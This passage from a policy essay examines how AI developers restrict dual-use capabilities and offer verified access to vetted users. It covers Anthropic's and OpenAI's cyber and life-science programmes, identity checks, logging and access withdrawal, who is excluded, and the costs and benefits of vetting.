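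The time until rivals catch up limits how much harm a removal can prevent. For ordinary cloning, that time may already be zero. Alibaba's small model dates from January 2026, two months before Mistral released Voxtral TTS without its encoder. In April, the *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) announced another open cloning model and urged anyone building products with it to consider watermarks and consent checks. A useful measure of that time would count only rivals that are good enough for the misuse in question and work in the victims' language, since a tool that fools English speakers may not fool Turkish speakers.

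The most direct evidence would show whether abuse falls or just moves elsewhere when a developer withdraws a tool. VibeVoice is a poor test because so many of its files stayed available. Grok is a better one because xAI could restrict the service for everyone at once. Fontana and colleagues measured the abuse that remained on X, but they counted only public conversations, so a man who moved to an undressing website would look the same in their data as one who stopped. Cuevas and Ribeiro's study of forums comes closer to a direct test, but it measured the effect of a new law, and people may respond differently when a tool disappears.

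Researchers would have to count abuse across several tools before and after a withdrawal to tell how much was prevented and how much moved elsewhere. They would also have to compare the trend with similar abuse that the withdrawal couldn't have affected. Suppose a tool accounts for 1,000 abusive clones a month, and the number falls to 100 after the developer restricts it. If clones from other tools rise by 600 a month more than expected from that comparison, the restriction has prevented 300 a month. A developer that looked only at its own records would see a fall of 900 and overestimate the benefit by a factor of three.

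## Keeping the capability for verified users

A developer that withholds a capability to give people time to prepare can still share it with those who most need to prepare. Anthropic thought that models as good at hacking as its Claude Mythos Preview could become more common within six to 12 months, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. It gave the model to selected defenders and kept it from everyone else. If it had shelved the model, software companies and power grid operators would have been no better prepared if similar models spread.

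With verified access, a developer removes a capability for the public but keeps it, usually with a looser filter, for people it has checked. Microsoft's requirement to apply for face identification and OpenAI's limit on copying voices from recordings are both examples. The check gives the developer information that isn't in the request, such as where the person works.

In the invented biology assistant described earlier, professional research made up 29.5% of the benefit and 59% of the harm, and no filter could bring the share of benefit lost plus the share of harm missed below 31%. Suppose the developer answers research questions only for verified researchers, who account for 60% of the research benefit and 2% of the research harm. The developer then loses 12.3% of the total benefit and fails to prevent 2.2% of the total harm, which add up to 14.5%. This is better than blocking research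 for everyone unless the total harm is more than 15 times the total benefit. If the check is worse and the people it admits account for 10% of the research harm, that limit drops to three times the benefit.

### What an applicant can prove

Identity is the easiest thing to check. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the guide to its scheme for security professionals, tells individuals to have a passport or similar document ready and says they may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number.

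An applicant's purpose is harder to check. Applicants describe their work, and those who want to practise attacks must also provide evidence, such as a professional certificate, a redacted test report or public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Workplace security matters because someone who steals a verified account can do whatever its owner could. Anthropic relies partly on the applicant's word. Organisations "attest" that their staff log in with a second proof of identity and, for higher levels of access, that the organisation has run background checks. Anthropic's software enforces some other rules directly, for example by keeping a workspace inactive until its access keys meet the requirements.

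Verification does not show what a person will do later. A security tester with an honest record can fall into debt next year and sell the vulnerabilities the model finds.

### Records and the power to withdraw access

Logs help with this problem because the developer can compare months of work with the purpose stated in the user's application. If a tester approved to attack her own employer's network starts probing a foreign bank, the developer can see the change even if each request looks professional. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. The cyber programme also requires by default that people can review what the automated monitors flag.

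Some organisations have an exemption that lets them use the programme internally with no data retention. For them, Anthropic has to rely much more on the first check and on filters that act immediately, which still cover verified users. Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data at every level of access, and it can narrow or withdraw anyone's access if it sees a violation.

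Withdrawing a user's access, like other punishments, comes too late to prevent a harm that requires only one answer from the model. The logs can still help the police, and they may deter users who know that the company has a copy of their passport.

### From Mythos Preview to a pair of models

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give Mythos Preview to "a small group of organizations" (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). It held the model back from general release because it believed nobody in the industry had yet built robust safeguards against misuse. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, bringing the total to roughly 200, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026).

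Later that month, Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved users. When the US government barred foreign users, Anthropic had to suspend both models for everyone because it had no immediate way to verify who its users were, Techzine reported.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) put their number at more than 100. DIGIT reported that Anthropic was still working with officials to extend access to more partners, including international ones, after Fable 5 came back.

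The current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. On a set of scientific tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. The gap is small because the safeguards rarely affected those tasks, but a virologist would run into them constantly.

An account's safeguards now matter more than the model it uses. With safeguards off, Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, beat the restricted Mythos 5.1 on both of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests and on protein design. That is presumably why the verification programmes cover ordinary Claude models as well as Mythos.

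### Three levels for security work

On 6 October Anthropic replaced its single level of access for security professionals with three levels. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the public models block most cybersecurity work, while defenders need the best tools to secure their systems. In the table, a *red team* is a group that attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses.

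| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | organisations and individuals | no default limit | two days |
| Red Team | authorised break-ins, writing code that exploits flaws | organisations | up to 75 | two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | organisations | up to 25 | none set |

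Anthropic reviews every application for the Specialized level with the US government. Applicants who qualify for a lower level can use it while they wait for a higher one, and anyone Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days. The guide doesn't give the number of applications or rejections, so outsiders can't tell whether a two-day decision comes from an efficient check or a shallow one.

### Slower progress in biology

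Fable 5's biology block left professional researchers with a weaker model, and Anthropic promised them another way to access the blocked capability. In August, Anthropic reported that it was working with the US government to set up an access programme for life scientists and had enrolled the first participants.

The Life Sciences Verification Program now offers life science professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that Anthropic calls "more permissive for biology-related work". These safeguards can still block some research. Approval for biology doesn't carry over to cybersecurity, or vice versa, so a company that secures hospital software and also designs drugs would have to apply to both programmes.

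Anthropic's other support for science doesn't include this access. It offers a science plan to principal investigators at academic and nonprofit institutions, but in August biologists and chemists on that plan still had only Opus models. A separate programme offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, but Anthropic says it can't extend access to nonpublic models through a free, high-volume scheme. A laboratory could therefore receive credits but have to spend them on a weaker model, unless it also passed verification.

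### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI launched its cybersecurity programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and opened it to individuals early. In April the company was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. TestingCatalog reported that individuals apply through ChatGPT and companies through OpenAI's sales channels.

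People who do more to prove they are defenders can get higher levels of access. The highest level includes GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

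OpenAI's thousands of people and Anthropic's 200 Glasswing partners don't show which company was more generous with access. Each partner is an organisation that may have many users, and the companies were sharing different models. OpenAI's figure was also for the size its programme was growing towards, and many of those people would get less than the highest level of access.

OpenAI is much stricter in the life sciences. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits only "select institutions" that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI asks applicants for biology access to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research has to fit the institution's mission. The company concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

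It makes some sense to require an institutional affiliation for biology but not for software security. Many people who maintain important software work alone, and a software company can often repair a flaw after an attack. Virologists who handle pathogens already need a laboratory with safety staff, so the requirement excludes few of them, but it does exclude people who do biology entirely on a computer.

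### Who misses out

Students depend on someone senior to apply for them. A doctoral student in a large laboratory may get access through a supervisor, while one at a small college may have nobody to ask. Independent researchers can get Anthropic's Defense level but not the Red Team level, however skilled they are. They would first have to find an institution under OpenAI's biology rules.

Small security firms can qualify for the Red Team level, but the requirements favor established ones. A firm can qualify with a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Without that or similar proof, it needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a report or client reference from the past 12 months. A new firm with one excellent tester would fail at least two of these requirements.

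Applicants in countries without well-known registries and certificates will find it harder to produce evidence that a reviewer in California recognises. Some may also distrust the reviewer. A foreign grid operator that wants the Specialized level must let the US government help examine its application, and it may not want another government to learn about its security work.

Identity checks also deter some honest people. Techzine noted that Anthropic's revised consumer policy could let it store a scan of a user's identity document and a template of their face. A journalist who investigates governments might reasonably refuse to provide these, even though she needs good security more than most applicants do.

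### Benefits that reach people without access

Someone who can't use a restricted model may still benefit from it. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical security flaws by June, and fixing a flaw protects everyone who runs the software, including the student and the journalist. Anthropic has since extended these indirect benefits by putting Mythos 5 into its Claude Security product. In October, it also began offering open-source projects free scans by its strongest models (Anthropic, 2026). Approved security firms can also use Claude for clients who receive the finished work but never prompt the model.

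The 10,000 flaws that partners found are good evidence that limited access can achieve a lot. However, the figure includes flaws whether or not partners fixed them, and partners would have found some of them with older tools. Anthropic wrote in October that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

A delayed benefit can also be worth having. If public access would bring a new drug to patients three years sooner than removal would, and verified access two years sooner, verified access keeps two-thirds of the gain. But this holds only when one person's use of the capability helps others. A company's access doesn't help a student learn virology, and somebody else's face-recognizing glasses don't help a blind person know who is in the room.

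Partial access can also become permanent more easily than full removal. The large companies and universities with the most influence over a developer are also the most likely to pass its checks. Once they have access, they have little reason to press for anyone else to get it. A developer could counter this by publishing how many applications it receives, how many it rejects and how long applicants wait, by country and type of applicant.

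### When checking people is worth the cost

Verification takes up the developer's staff time and requires applicants to make an effort and give up some privacy. If a check costs $200 in all and a security tester gains $20,000 a year from the tool, the check uses up 1% of the first year's benefit. Someone who edits holiday photos may gain $10 a year, so the same check would cost 20 times the first year's benefit.

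Vetting also becomes less accurate as the number of users grows. Staff can get to know 200 organisations, but not the 50 million users of an image editor. If one in 10,000 of those users intends to make fake nudes, that is 5,000 people, nearly all of whom have a genuine passport. An identity check might deter some of them, but it couldn't show which users they are. For a capability that millions use casually, the developer will usually do better to filter requests or remove a narrower capability.

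The more severe the possible harm, the more reason a developer has to check users and the fewer it should approve. Suppose each approved biologist has a one in 100,000 chance per year of attempting misuse, and one such attempt in 100 causes a disaster costing $1 trillion. Each approval then adds $100,000 a year of expected harm. Giving the stronger model to a researcher designing a vaccine might easily benefit society by more than that, but giving it to a colleague who only wants papers summarized would not. So the developer should ask what each person needs the capability for, even when it doesn't doubt their honesty, and approve named users instead of a whole university.
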